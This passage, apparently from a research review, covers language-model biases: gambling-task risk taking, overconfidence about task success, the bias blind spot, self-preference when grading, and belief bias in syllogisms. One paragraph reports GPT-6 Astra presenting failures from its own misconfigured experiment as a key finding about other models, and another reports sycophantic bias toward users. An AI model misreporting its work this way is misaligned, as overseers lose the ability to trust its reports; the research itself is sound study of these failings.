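| Model picks a new bet each round, up to $100 | 80% | 100% | $31.10 |

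Neither choosing a bet once nor the higher limit made much difference to bankruptcy. Bankruptcies increased greatly when the model could change its bet after a loss. It then always bet again after its first loss, and usually went bankrupt through a long series of moderate bets.

### Do the risky bets reflect a belief in control?

Bets alone can't establish whether a model keeps betting because it overestimates its chance of winning. If choosing the bet created a sense of control, even a single choice should have a substantial effect, but Llama's bankruptcy rate rose only from 2% to 5% with a single choice. The jump after losses looks more like an attempt to win the money back.

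Goals had a similar effect in a second game, in which models chose between three losing gambles and a safe exit. Telling models to set their own target raised the bankruptcy rate from about 19% to 36%. By a strict count, models told to do this raised their target during 25% to 37% of games, while the other models almost never did. In one game, GPT-4o-mini had $70 left, cited the need to recover from its last loss, and aimed for $100.

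A player with such a target can know the odds and still choose to bet. At the slot machine, someone with $70 who bets $15 has a 30% chance of reaching $100 in that round, while someone who stops has no chance. If reaching $100 is all that matters, betting is the better choice even though it loses money on average. The player's mistake is then adopting the target, or raising it after reaching it, rather than holding a false belief about the machine.

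Llama went bankrupt in 79% of its games with self-chosen bets even when the prompt stated both the 30% chance of winning and the threefold payout. A fairer comparison, using data from four models, is between prompts with equal numbers of additions. The bankruptcy rate was about 5 to 8 percentage points lower when these prompts stated both the chance and the payout, so ignorance of the odds can explain only a small part of the behaviour.

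Lee and colleagues also searched the models' written reasoning for signs of distorted thinking. Their main list of keywords covers belief in patterns, chasing losses, misjudged probabilities and rising goals, but not control. A second list, based on definitions from gambling research, does include the illusion of control, with expressions such as "my strategy", "if I just", and talk of beating or timing the machine. When the prompt told models to set a goal, the language on this second list became more common in all six models, by 4 to 45 points. Most of the increase came from expressions of an illusion of control and of "impaired control", such as needing to win back losses.

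These keyword matches are weak evidence that models believe they have control. A model that writes "my strategy is to stop now" would match the list while making the best possible decision, and an instruction to set a goal naturally prompts talk of strategy. Lee and colleagues note that nobody has checked their keyword rules against human judgement. Even the examples they selected are mixed. After winning two $5 bets and losing two $10 bets, Claude 3.5 Haiku concluded that smaller bets might help. This is an error because the size of a bet doesn't affect the chance of winning. GPT-4.1-mini wrote only that some of its $5 bets had won and some had lost.

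Researchers could test this more directly by asking the model to estimate its chance of winning before each bet. A model that answers 30% and bets anyway may be making a bad decision, but it isn't overestimating its control.

### Forecasting success at real tasks

Real tasks provide a better standard than business scenarios because researchers can compare a model's forecast with its actual success rate. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks before trying it. Every model overestimated its success rate.

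Barkan and colleagues then offered models a series of nine paid contracts. A success earned $1 and a failure cost $1, and the researchers picked the tasks so that each model could solve half of them. Accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. The models saw the results of their earlier contracts, but their average forecast of success stayed above 50%. Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 learned to turn down more contracts and earned much more, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their forecasts, so most of their losses came from inaccurate forecasts. This is clearer evidence that models overestimate their success than the slot machine results are, because the researchers recorded the models' estimates as well as their decisions.

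Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found larger errors on 100 harder software tasks. One copy of a model wrote a solution, and another copy reviewed it and estimated the chance that it was correct:

| | Actual success rate | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% |

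Before any work began, Gemini's average estimate was 99%. However, when Claude reviewed solutions that were three-quarters finished, its average estimate of 17% was 10 points too low. Claude's estimates had fallen by similar amounts during tasks that succeeded and tasks that failed, so the drop gave little warning of failure. The developers have since replaced all three models.

*Blind Spots* (October 2026) found the same problem when it compared small and larger models on command-line tasks. Each model forecast its success from the task description alone. The best-calibrated model, GLM-5.2, overestimated its success by 13 points on one set of tasks, and the worst, Qwen3.5-9B, by 38 points. On a harder set, the errors grew to 15 and 41 points because the models' forecasts fell less than their performance did.

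These results fit the broad definition of the illusion of control, which includes overestimating one's chance of success, but they don't show that models overestimate their own influence specifically. When Kaddour and colleagues had models review solutions from other companies' models, the estimates were also too high, and Gemini rated GPT's solutions 19 points higher than its own. At least part of the error therefore seems to come from a general readiness to accept plausible-looking code. Researchers could isolate the part that concerns control by asking a model to forecast, before any work starts, its own success and that of another model with the same record. An illusion of control would make the model's forecast for itself higher.

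## Do models think they are less biased than others?

Some language models rate themselves as less biased than the average person, and in the benchmark by Zhou and colleagues GPT-4o did so by a wider margin than people do. Showing that such a model is wrong is harder, because it may really be less biased than the people it compares itself with. Behavioural studies show that models often misjudge their own biases, but few of these studies also measure how models rate the biases of others, which is necessary to demonstrate a bias blind spot.

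### How the questionnaire works

Irene Scopelliti and colleagues published the 14-item questionnaire behind that result in 2015. The score for each item is the rating for the average person minus the self-rating, both on a scale from 1 to 7. Suppose a respondent gives these ratings on three items:

| | Self | Average person | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwagon effect (following the crowd) | 3 | 5 | 2 |
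| Halo effect (overrating attractive people) | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Ostrich effect (avoiding bad news) | 5 | 4 | −1 |

The average difference is 2/3, or about 0.67. This respondent says they avoid bad news more than most people do, but still shows a blind spot overall.

Real scores are similar in size. In the first of two experiments by Mandel and colleagues, 653 Canadian and American adults rated themselves 4.20 on average and the average survey respondent 4.73, a gap of 0.53. The gap ranged from 0.18 for the halo effect to 0.79 for the tendency to blame victims of assault for their own misfortune. Rea (2015), in *Researchers Find Everyone Has a Bias Blind Spot*, reports that only one of 661 adults in the research by Scopelliti and colleagues said they were more biased than the average person. The size of the blind spot was unrelated to intelligence or to how biased people's decisions were. People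 with a large blind spot were more likely to ignore advice and learned less from training meant to reduce bias.

### Why people rate themselves as less biased

Mandel and colleagues rejected the explanation that people with a large blind spot are simply right that they are less biased than others. People who did better on a test of cognitive ability did have slightly larger blind spots, with a correlation of 0.20 in both experiments. But the 404 participants in the second experiment also completed tasks that measured six biases directly. Of the six, only the halo effect was weaker in people who had a large blind spot for it.

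An older explanation of the blind spot is that people judge themselves by looking inward, where they find no biased motives, but judge others by how people usually behave. Participants who were asked how they had reached their ratings reported relying mostly on how people usually behave, even when they rated themselves. They relied on this slightly less for themselves than for others, which fits the explanation, but the difference accounted for only about 1% of the variation in the blind spot.

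The evidence was better for a third explanation, the wording of the questionnaire. Many items begin with a phrase such as "Psychologists have claimed that some people show". Respondents who accept this have a reason to give the average person a high rating but have learned nothing about themselves. In the first experiment, 74% of participants rated others above the midpoint of the scale on average, while only 50% rated themselves above it. Self-ratings also varied more than ratings of others, as expected if the descriptions constrain only the ratings of others. Pronin and colleagues had earlier found almost no gap between students' ratings of themselves and of a parent, whom they knew as an individual, though affection for the parent could also explain that result.

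If this explanation is right, part of the human blind spot is a reasonable response to the questions rather than an error of self-knowledge. The explanation applies even more strongly to language models. The items describe what people do, and a model is not a person, so it could consistently accept every description and still give itself low ratings. For some items, a low rating might even be literally correct. One item describes people who fail to help in an emergency because others are present, but a chat model has never been a bystander. Another describes being less generous to people of a different race, but a chat model has no race.

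### When a low self-rating is an error

A test of the blind spot in models therefore has to compare their self-ratings with their measured bias. Predictions of a rate make this easier than ratings from 1 to 7. Researchers could ask a model how often it will give the biased answer on a set of problems, and how often people will, and then measure both. Let s and o be the measured rates for the model itself and for the others, and let ŝ and ô be the model's predictions. The error in the comparison is:

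blind spot = (ô − ŝ) − (o − s)

Suppose the model predicts 10% for itself and 40% for people, and the measured rates are 25% and 38%. The predicted gap is 30 percentage points and the real gap is 13, so the blind spot is 17 points. Of these, 15 come from underestimating its own bias and 2 from overestimating other people's. If the model had made the same predictions but given the biased answer on only 8% of the problems, the real gap would have been 30 points and the blind spot zero.

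Separating the two errors is useful because the difference between them may not show which one produced an effect. Mandel and colleagues found the same correlation between cognitive ability and the blind spot in both of their experiments, but for different reasons. People with higher ability rated themselves as less biased in the first experiment and rated others as more biased in the second.

Researchers also need to specify whom the model should compare itself with. Models in the benchmark by Zhou and colleagues generally showed less bias than people on the cognitive science tests, so a model that rates itself as less biased than the average American may be right. Other models would make a stricter comparison. Researchers could ask ten models to rate themselves and the average of the ten, much as Pronin and colleagues asked students to compare themselves with their classmates. As with the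 students, a consistent gap between the two ratings would reveal an error even without a separate measurement of bias. However, a model may have little information about models released after its training data was collected.

It can also be unclear whom a model is rating when it rates "itself". Zhou and colleagues told their models to act like a participant in a survey, so GPT-4o may have been describing an imagined person. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025), the assigned role changed how confident GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Llama 3 70B were. They were overconfident when answering as an expert and underconfident when answering as an average person or a layperson, though their accuracy stayed about the same in every role.

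One study has compared models' self-ratings with their behaviour, though for altruism rather than bias. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) found that 24 models rated themselves at 77.5% on average but behaved altruistically 65.6% of the time. Eighteen models overrated themselves by more than 5 percentage points. Grok 4 Fast had the largest gap, at 89% against 56%. A questionnaire score and a rate of altruistic choices measure slightly different things, so the exact gap depends on how the researchers converted one scale to the other. These figures also don't show whether the models would have overrated other models just as much, so the study covers only the self-rating half of a blind spot test.

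### How models rate other people

A blind spot score compares a rating of oneself with a rating of others, and the rating of others depends on who they are. *What social stratifications in bias blind spot can tell us* (Bentley, Evans and Naughtin, 2025) compared ratings by language models and people in a series of studies. Both the models and the human participants rated people with lower educational, financial and social status more negatively, and the models did so significantly more.

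This result matters for the blind spot questionnaire because a model's score depends on whom it compares itself with. Suppose a model always rates itself 3 for the bandwagon effect, but rates university graduates 4 and people who left school early 6. Its blind spot would be 1 point when compared with graduates and 3 points when compared with early school leavers. "The average American" doesn't specify education or income, so two models could get different scores because they assume different ones. As with self-ratings, a harsher rating of one group is an error only if that group is no more biased than the others, which a separate test would have to establish.

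Bentley and colleagues also found that human participants were less aware of how likely this kind of bias was in AI than in themselves. People who use a model to assess others may therefore fail to correct for bias in its assessments of those with lower status.

### Models that reject a bias and still show it

A model can oppose a stereotype when asked about it and still follow it in a decision. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4 did well on existing tests of social bias. When a question about people from different social groups didn't give enough information to answer it, GPT-4 correctly chose "not enough info" 98% of the time.

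Bai and colleagues then used an indirect test, adapted from one psychologists use on people. The model pairs each word in a list with one of two social groups. In one example, GPT-4 paired all eight pleasant words, such as "lovely" and "joyful", with "white" and all eight unpleasant ones, such as "awful" and "nasty", with "black". Across the eight models, the associations were biased for 19 of 21 stereotypes.

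The researchers also asked the models to make decisions that a stereotype could influence. GPT-4 overwhelmingly disagreed with the statement "women are bad at managing people". But when it had to assign a wedding workshop and a management workshop to a young couple, Julia and Ben, it tended to give Ben the management workshop. The models' decisions were less biased than their word associations. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* found a similar effect in medical cases, where models subtly gave lower priority to patients of low socioeconomic status.

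These results only resemble a bias blind spot, because a model that disagrees with a sexist statement is giving an opinion about women and may not be making any claim about its own decisions. To test self-knowledge with the workshop problem, researchers could ask GPT-4 in advance how often it would give Ben the management workshop across 100 such couples, and how often another model would.

In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) come closer to answering this question because they compare how a model reasons with how it judges someone else who reasons the same way. They gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet a problem about a man and a woman at the same hospital, one a doctor and the other a nurse. The models estimated how likely each was to be the doctor, both before and after learning that one of them had performed surgery. Their answers were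 close to those required by Bayes' rule. In another task, the models judged the competence and morality of a person who had reasoned in the same way, and they condemned that person more harshly than people do.

The models therefore held someone else's reasoning to a stricter standard than they had followed themselves. But they did not rate their own answers, so it is unclear whether they would have excused them. If GPT-4o saw its own estimate in a new conversation and called that sexist too, the problem would be that it uses different standards when solving a problem and when judging a solution, not that it has a flattering view of itself.

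### Can a model tell how a bias affects its own decisions?

A model must be able to estimate what it would have decided without the biasing information to rate its own bias accurately. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) tested this ability in GPT-4.1 and a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Christian and Mazor wrote 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan or a promotion. Each came in eight versions that differed only in the person's race and gender, plus a "blinded" version that mentioned neither.

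Researchers can't make a person forget an applicant's gender and decide again, but they can give a model the blinded version in a new conversation. This provides a right answer for the question "What would you have decided if you hadn't known?" Christian and Mazor measured the distance between answers in log odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no". On this scale, a move of 3.85 from an even chance raises the probability of "yes" from 50% to about 98%. The average distances from the blinded answer were as follows:

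| Instruction to the model | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.85 | 1.34 |
| Do not discriminate | 4.85 | 2.48 |
| Ignore race and gender | 4.64 | 2.49 |
| Estimate the decision without knowing them | 9.24 | 5.46 |

Both models moved furthest from their blinded answers when Christian and Mazor asked them to estimate those answers. The instructions reduced some groups' average advantage over others, but they also changed the models' answers in ways that had nothing to do with removing information. Qwen, for example, became much more likely to say "yes" to everyone. In one scholarship case, GPT-4.1 went from favouring male applicants to favouring female ones when asked to answer as if it didn't know their gender.

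Distances in log odds exaggerate the effect on actual decisions. A shift from 10 to 14 counts as a large error, but the probability of "yes" is above 99.99% at both values. The failure is still informative about the models' self-knowledge, because they were asked directly about their own behaviour and their answers were further off than if they had ignored the question.

Christian and Mazor then gave the models a tool for sending a prompt to a fresh copy of themselves. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 used the tool in 24% of cases and Qwen in 30%. When told not to discriminate, they almost never used it. The researchers also supplied a properly blinded answer themselves, and both models usually adopted it. Their decisions then came closer to the blinded ones than with any of the other methods, and no longer significantly favoured any group.

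Blinded copies helped less in a second set of problems, where the model had to take sides in a dispute between the user and someone else, such as a roommate. The blinded copy saw both accounts without knowing which was the user's. GPT-4.1 followed the copy's verdict 83% of the time when it favoured the user and 76% of the time when it didn't. Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly biased towards the user. That conclusion may be too strong, since a general tendency to agree could produce the same seven-point difference. But the models did have an unbiased verdict available when they overruled it.

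Of the behavioural studies, this one is the most relevant to the bias blind spot, because it tests whether a model can detect the effect of a bias on its own decisions. However, it doesn't test whether the model can detect that effect on others. GPT-4.1 might be equally bad at estimating how Qwen, or a human loan officer, would decide without knowing the applicant's race. In that case, it would have a general difficulty imagining not knowing something, as people do, rather than a particular blindness to its own bias.

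### Do models prefer their own work?

Developers often use language models to grade the output of other models. These graders may show self-preference, which is the tendency to rate their own output above output of equal quality from others. The definition specifies equal quality because a model that rates its own output highest may be right.

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human ratings to account for quality. In simplified form, their model of a grader's score is:

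score = β × quality + γ (if the output is the grader's own)

Here β measures how closely the grader follows the human ratings and γ measures its self-preference. With β = 0.8 and γ = 0.25, an answer of quality 0.5 would receive 0.65 if the grader wrote it and 0.40 if another model did. Nine models answered 596 prompts and graded one another's answers, and three trained people rated every answer. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, two older Claude models showed almost no preference, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down.

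Whether a model appears to favor itself can depend on whether its scores are compared with those of other models or human experts. In *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026), a study of models that assess the financial risk of merchants, Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored its own work 0.31 points lower than the consensus of other models, but 0.20 points higher than human experts did. GPT-5.1 scored its own work 0.33 points lower than other models did and agreed almost exactly with the experts.

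Recent models can also overlook faults in their own work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe a case in *We tried to automate Epoch*, which reports tests based on the daily work of the research group Epoch AI. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. In a person, this would look like blaming others for one's own error, but a single case can't show whether the model did that or simply failed to check the setup.

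When a model prefers its own output to a person's, it may be because it prefers the way AI writes. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, found that models chose items described in AI-written text more often than people did. A grader that ranks its own answer above a person's might rank a different model's answer above the person's just as often, in which case it would not be favoring its own work in particular.

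In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed writing style as a factor by having ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, choose story ingredients from a list of 200 ready-made sentences. Each model chose 20 sentences and repeated this 30 times. The same models then graded all 300 selections from 1 to 7 without knowing which model had made each one. GPT-5.5 rated its own selections 0.86 points higher than the others and Claude rated its own 0.51 higher, while Grok 4.3 rated its own 0.67 lower. Most of this reflected real differences in quality, since selections that scored well with their own maker usually scored well with the other graders. The average self-preference was 0.003 points after adjusting for quality and each grader's strictness, and excluding two graders that gave nearly everything the same marks.

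Labels brought the preference back. The researchers paired selections that a grader had scored about equally and presented each one both as "your own selection" and as the work of "another language model". The label "your own" raised the score by 0.43 points on average, whether or not it was true. All ten graders gave higher scores under this label, but they differed in which label moved them away from their unlabelled scores:

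| | Labelled as own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 | −0.34 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +0.15 | −0.39 |

The effect was smaller when the models graded research proposals, about 0.2 points for overall quality on a scale from 1 to 10. It was slightly reversed for feasibility, so the label does not raise every score.

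Anonymous labels matter here because a model's reputation can affect how graders judge its output. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), Claude chose its own output 46.7% of the time without labels and 60% of the time with the real names shown. The other graders also preferred Claude's output when they saw its name, so the increase may reflect Claude's reputation rather than a preference for its own output.

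None of these grading studies measures the bias blind spot, because self-preference concerns the quality of work rather than bias. A small change to the label experiment would measure it. Researchers could show a model the same slanted argument twice, labeled once as its own and once as another model's, and ask each time how biased the reasoning is. Because the argument is identical, rating it as less biased under the model's own label would be an error, however biased the model really is.

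## Do models judge an argument by whether they believe its conclusion?

Many language models do, especially when they answer without first working through the argument. In recent tests, their most common such error is to reject a valid argument whose conclusion is false in the real world. The best models of 2025 hardly ever make this error on short syllogisms, and most others make it less often when they write out their reasoning. However, some of the reported belief bias is a general reluctance to answer "valid".

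### Four kinds of argument

The benchmark by Zhou and colleagues used only four pairs of syllogisms, too few to separate belief bias from chance. Larger tests use the design that Evans and colleagues used with people, which combines valid and invalid arguments with believable and unbelievable conclusions:

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | All birds have feathers. Robins are birds. So robins have feathers. | All charcoal is processed biomass fuel. All ceramics are charcoal. So all ceramics are processed biomass fuel. |
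| Invalid | All flowers need water. Roses need water. So roses are flowers. | All insects need oxygen. Mice need oxygen. So mice are insects. |

The argument about ceramics comes from *BIS Reasoning 1.0* (Nguyen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a set of 5,000 Japanese syllogisms. The other three come from *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2026). The two invalid arguments have the same form, and both fail because two things can share a need without one being a kind of the other.

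A valid argument with a false conclusion must have at least one false premise, because true premises would make the conclusion true. Here the false premise is that all ceramics are charcoal. Researchers therefore have to ask respondents to ignore whether the premises are true and judge only whether the conclusion follows from them.

Let VB, VU, IB and IU be the percentages of arguments that respondents accept in the four cells, where V and I stand for valid and invalid, and B and U for believable and unbelievable. Three numbers summarise the results:

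effect of logic = (VB + VU)/2 − (IB + IU)/2

effect of belief = (VB + IB)/2 − (VU + IU)/2

interaction = (IB − IU) − (VB − VU)

A perfect reasoner would score 100 for logic and 0 for both belief and the interaction. The students in the 1983 experiment accepted 92% of VB arguments, 46% of VU, 92% of IB and 8% of IU. The effect of logic was 69 − 50 = 19 points, and the effect of belief was 92 − 27 = 65 points. Belief had a larger effect on invalid arguments (84 points) than on valid ones (46 points), so the interaction was 84 − 46 = 38 points. Evans and colleagues found this kind of interaction in all three of their experiments.

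### Does belief change the reasoning or only the answer?

Psychologists disagree about what causes this interaction. Newstead, Pollard and colleagues (1992), in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*, describe two explanations. One, selective scrutiny, is that people look at the conclusion first and check the logic only if they find it unbelievable. The other is that people misunderstand what it means for a conclusion to follow necessarily, so they might accept a believable conclusion that the premises allow but do not prove.

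The students' comments while they worked offer some support for selective scrutiny. *Belief Bias, Logical Reasoning and Presentation Order on the Syllogistic Evaluation Task* reports that belief had more influence on students who referred to the conclusion first, and that students who started from the premises reasoned better.

Alternatively, believing a conclusion may not change how people reason, but only make them readier to say "valid". Suppose a person forms an impression of each argument's strength and answers "valid" when it is above some threshold. These impressions average 0 for invalid arguments and 1 for valid ones, and both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. With a threshold of 0.5 for unbelievable conclusions, the person accepts 69% of the valid arguments and 31% of the invalid ones. Lowering the threshold to −1 for believable conclusions raises these figures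 to 98% and 84%. This produces an interaction of about 25 points, although the person's ability to tell valid arguments from invalid ones hasn't changed.

This simple version doesn't quite fit the 1983 results, because the students accepted valid and invalid arguments equally often when the conclusion was believable. The results do fit a version in which valid arguments vary more in strength than invalid ones. Four acceptance rates alone aren't enough to tell whether that version is right or whether the students reasoned worse about believable conclusions.

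Dube, Rotello and Heit argued in 2010 that belief bias is a response bias of this kind, as Poddar and colleagues note. The 2010 study used confidence ratings, which show how acceptance of valid and invalid arguments changes as the threshold moves. For a language model, researchers could use the probability it assigns to the answer "valid".

A test with only valid arguments can't separate these explanations. Suppose a model accepts 46% of valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. If it also accepts 46% of the invalid ones, it isn't following the logic. If it accepts only 2% of them, it follows the logic fairly well but sets a high threshold for accepting arguments. Researchers also need arguments with believable conclusions to find out whether belief affects that threshold.

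### The first comparisons with people

In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022), Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues gave people and language models the same three kinds of logic problem. They wrote new problems so that the models could not have seen them in training. The models in the final version, published in 2024, included GPT-3.5 and several from Google, such as Chinchilla and PaLM 2.

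The easiest task was to complete a sentence such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then...". The options were that seas are bigger than puddles, which is true in the real world, and that seas are smaller than puddles, which follows from the premise. People and models nearly always chose the second option, and the researchers found no significant effect of belief on accuracy.

Syllogisms were harder, and belief had a clear effect on accuracy. People and all the models did better when logic and belief agreed. People, GPT-3.5 and two of the Google models showed an interaction like the one from 1983, mostly accepting believable conclusions whether or not they followed. Two other Google models, Chinchilla and the medium-sized PaLM 2, showed no interaction. When made-up words replaced the real ones, people and models leaned slightly towards answering "valid", so some of their readiness to accept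 arguments did not depend on belief.

The third task was a card puzzle that Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. Testing the rule requires turning over the D and the 7, because a D on the back of the 7 would break it. Many people choose the 3 instead of the 7, although nothing on the back of the 3 could break the rule. They do much better when the cards represent drinkers and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21.

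In the experiment by Lampinen and colleagues, familiar rules of this sort helped people and most of the models. The models were generally more accurate than people but depended more on familiar content. Researchers call this a "content effect", a broader term for any influence of a problem's subject matter on how well people or models handle its logic. It is not strictly belief bias, because the puzzle has no conclusion to believe or doubt.

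Bertolazzi, Gatt and Bernardi (2024), in *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models as Soft Reasoners*, had models choose a conclusion instead of judging one. Each problem gave two premises and nine options, including "nothing follows". Most of the Pythia and Llama models tested chose correctly less often when the right conclusion was false in the real world.

Failing to recognise when no conclusion followed was a bigger problem for the models than belief. The best model chose "nothing follows" only 32.5% of the time when it was the right answer, compared with about 41% for people in earlier studies. Llama 3 8B's answers were consistent with simply matching the wording of the premises, for instance choosing a conclusion with "some" when a premise contained "some". The researchers wrote unbelievable versions only for premises with a valid conclusion, so their results don't show how often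 belief led a model to a conclusion that didn't follow.

### What a test of valid arguments can show

All 5,000 syllogisms in *BIS Reasoning 1.0* are valid and have unbelievable conclusions. Nguyen and colleagues compared models' accuracy on them with their accuracy on NeuBAROCO, an older set of syllogisms without this restriction:

| | BIS | NeuBAROCO |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 59.5% | 67.7% |
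| Claude 3 Sonnet | 20.3% | 78.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 7.2% | 61.1% |

Claude 3 Opus scored well below chance on BIS, so it must have rejected valid arguments fairly systematically. Its higher score on the other dataset suggests that the unbelievable conclusions were part of the reason. But the datasets also differ in other ways, such as their mix of valid and invalid arguments. A model that answered "invalid" to nearly everything would score very low on BIS but could do reasonably well on a dataset with many invalid arguments.

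The same problem affects the results for different prompts. Nguyen and colleagues retested GPT-4o on problems it had got wrong. It solved 87% of them when asked to reason step by step and 76% when told to concentrate on logic. These prompts may have improved its reasoning, but any prompt that made it answer "valid" more often would also have raised its score.

### Results from all four cells

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, avoided this problem by testing ten open models on all four kinds of argument. They wrote 1,280 syllogisms about familiar categories, such as labradors, dogs and canines, and tested the models on 30% of them. When told to reply only "valid" or "invalid", the models accepted arguments at rates such as these:

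| | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 29% | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 92% | 32% | 13% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100% | 61% | 33% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 99% | 75% | 18% | 6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96% | 90% | 14% | 8% |

For Qwen2.5-32B, the effect of logic was 63 points and the effect of belief was 35. The model relied on logic much more than the students in the 1983 study did, and on belief about half as much. Belief affected all ten models, from 6 points for Qwen3-32B to 42 for Qwen2.5-7B.

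These models also made different mistakes from people. The students' worst error was to accept invalid arguments with believable conclusions. The models mostly rejected those, but they often rejected valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. In nine of the ten models, belief had a larger effect on valid arguments than on invalid ones. In the tenth, Qwen3-32B, the two effects were equal.

The models may have been partly judging whether an argument was sound, meaning that it is valid and its premises are true. Every valid argument with a false conclusion is unsound, so a model that judged soundness would reject all of them, and would correctly reject every invalid argument. Qwen2.5-14B came close to this pattern. Judging soundness would still be a mistake, since the prompt asked only whether the conclusion followed from the premises, but it differs from accepting an invalid argument because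 its conclusion is true. Researchers could test this explanation by comparing valid arguments that have false premises and true conclusions with valid arguments in which everything is true.

A high threshold for calling an argument valid could also explain the difference from people. If a model rejects nearly all invalid arguments whatever their conclusions, belief can have little effect on its answers to them.

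Most of the effect disappeared when the models reasoned in writing before answering. The effect of belief then ranged from −1 to 15 points, and every model answered at least 89% of the problems correctly. Qwen2.5-7B showed the largest remaining effect, accepting 96% of valid arguments with believable conclusions and 71% of those with unbelievable ones. Bertolazzi and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the models and found that their internal representations of validity and plausibility were similar.

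### When reluctance looks like belief bias

Poddar and colleagues tested 14 models, including several leading models from 2025, on 160 syllogisms. They measured belief bias as a model's accuracy when logic and belief agree minus its accuracy when they conflict. The average bias was 10.8 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.6 each had a bias below 2 points and answered at least 99% of the problems correctly, while Llama 3.2 3B had a bias of 46.9 points.

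The larger figures are misleading because of how the researchers classified the problems. Half of the syllogisms use made-up words such as "blargs" and "zimons", and the researchers counted their conclusions as unbelievable. "Unbelievable" conclusions therefore far outnumber believable ones among both the invalid arguments (64 to 20) and the valid ones (58 to 18). This means that most of the problems where logic and belief supposedly agree are invalid arguments, and most of those where they conflict are valid. A model that answered "invalid" every time, without reading the arguments, would be right on 64 of the 82 problems in the first group (78%) and 20 of the 78 in the second (26%). Its measured belief bias would be the difference, 52 points.

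For any model whose answers don't depend on belief, the expected score on this test is:

expected bias = 0.52 × (accuracy on invalid arguments − accuracy on valid arguments)

The published results make it possible to calculate this figure for each model and subtract it from the reported bias:

| | Reported bias | Expected without belief | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | +46.9 | +42.9 | +4.0 |
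| Llama 3.3 70B | +31.6 | +23.1 | +8.5 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | +28.0 | +29.8 | −1.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | +12.5 | +2.4 | +10.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +7.9 | +4.2 | +3.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.4 | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −13.7 | −24.6 | +10.9 |

Llama 3.2 3B accepted only 16% of valid arguments, and this reluctance explains nearly all of its reported bias. Gemma 3 27B accepted more than half of the invalid arguments, which gave it a negative score and hid a real effect of belief. Correcting for these tendencies lowers the average bias score over all 14 models from 10.8 points to about 4. The corrected figures probably understate the effect on ordinary arguments, because half of the problems use made-up words like "blargs", which a model can't have beliefs about.

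The made-up words allow a more direct comparison because each syllogism appears with both real and invented words. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same answer to both versions 99% of the time, and Llama 3.1 8B did so 76% of the time. Some of Llama's changes may have been random, but the content of a syllogism made almost no difference to Gemini's answers.

### The 2026 competition

SemEval, an annual series of language-processing competitions, included a task in 2026 on separating the logic of an argument from its content. The main version used English syllogisms, and other versions added irrelevant premises or used up to 12 languages, including Swahili and Telugu. In one example, the premises are that not all canines are fish and that no fish are mammals. The conclusion, that every canine is a mammal, is true but doesn't follow from them.

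The organisers combined accuracy and the content effect, both on a scale from 0 to 100, into a single score:

score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect))

*UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues, 2026) shows that chance alone can greatly lower a system's score under this formula. The main test had only 191 syllogisms, or about 48 of each kind. If a system ignores content and answers 98% of them correctly, its few errors will still fall unevenly across the four kinds. This produces an average content effect of about 2.3, which lowers the score from 98 to about 45. The researchers compared the entries with simulated unbiased systems and found that only four entries had a content effect larger than chance could explain.

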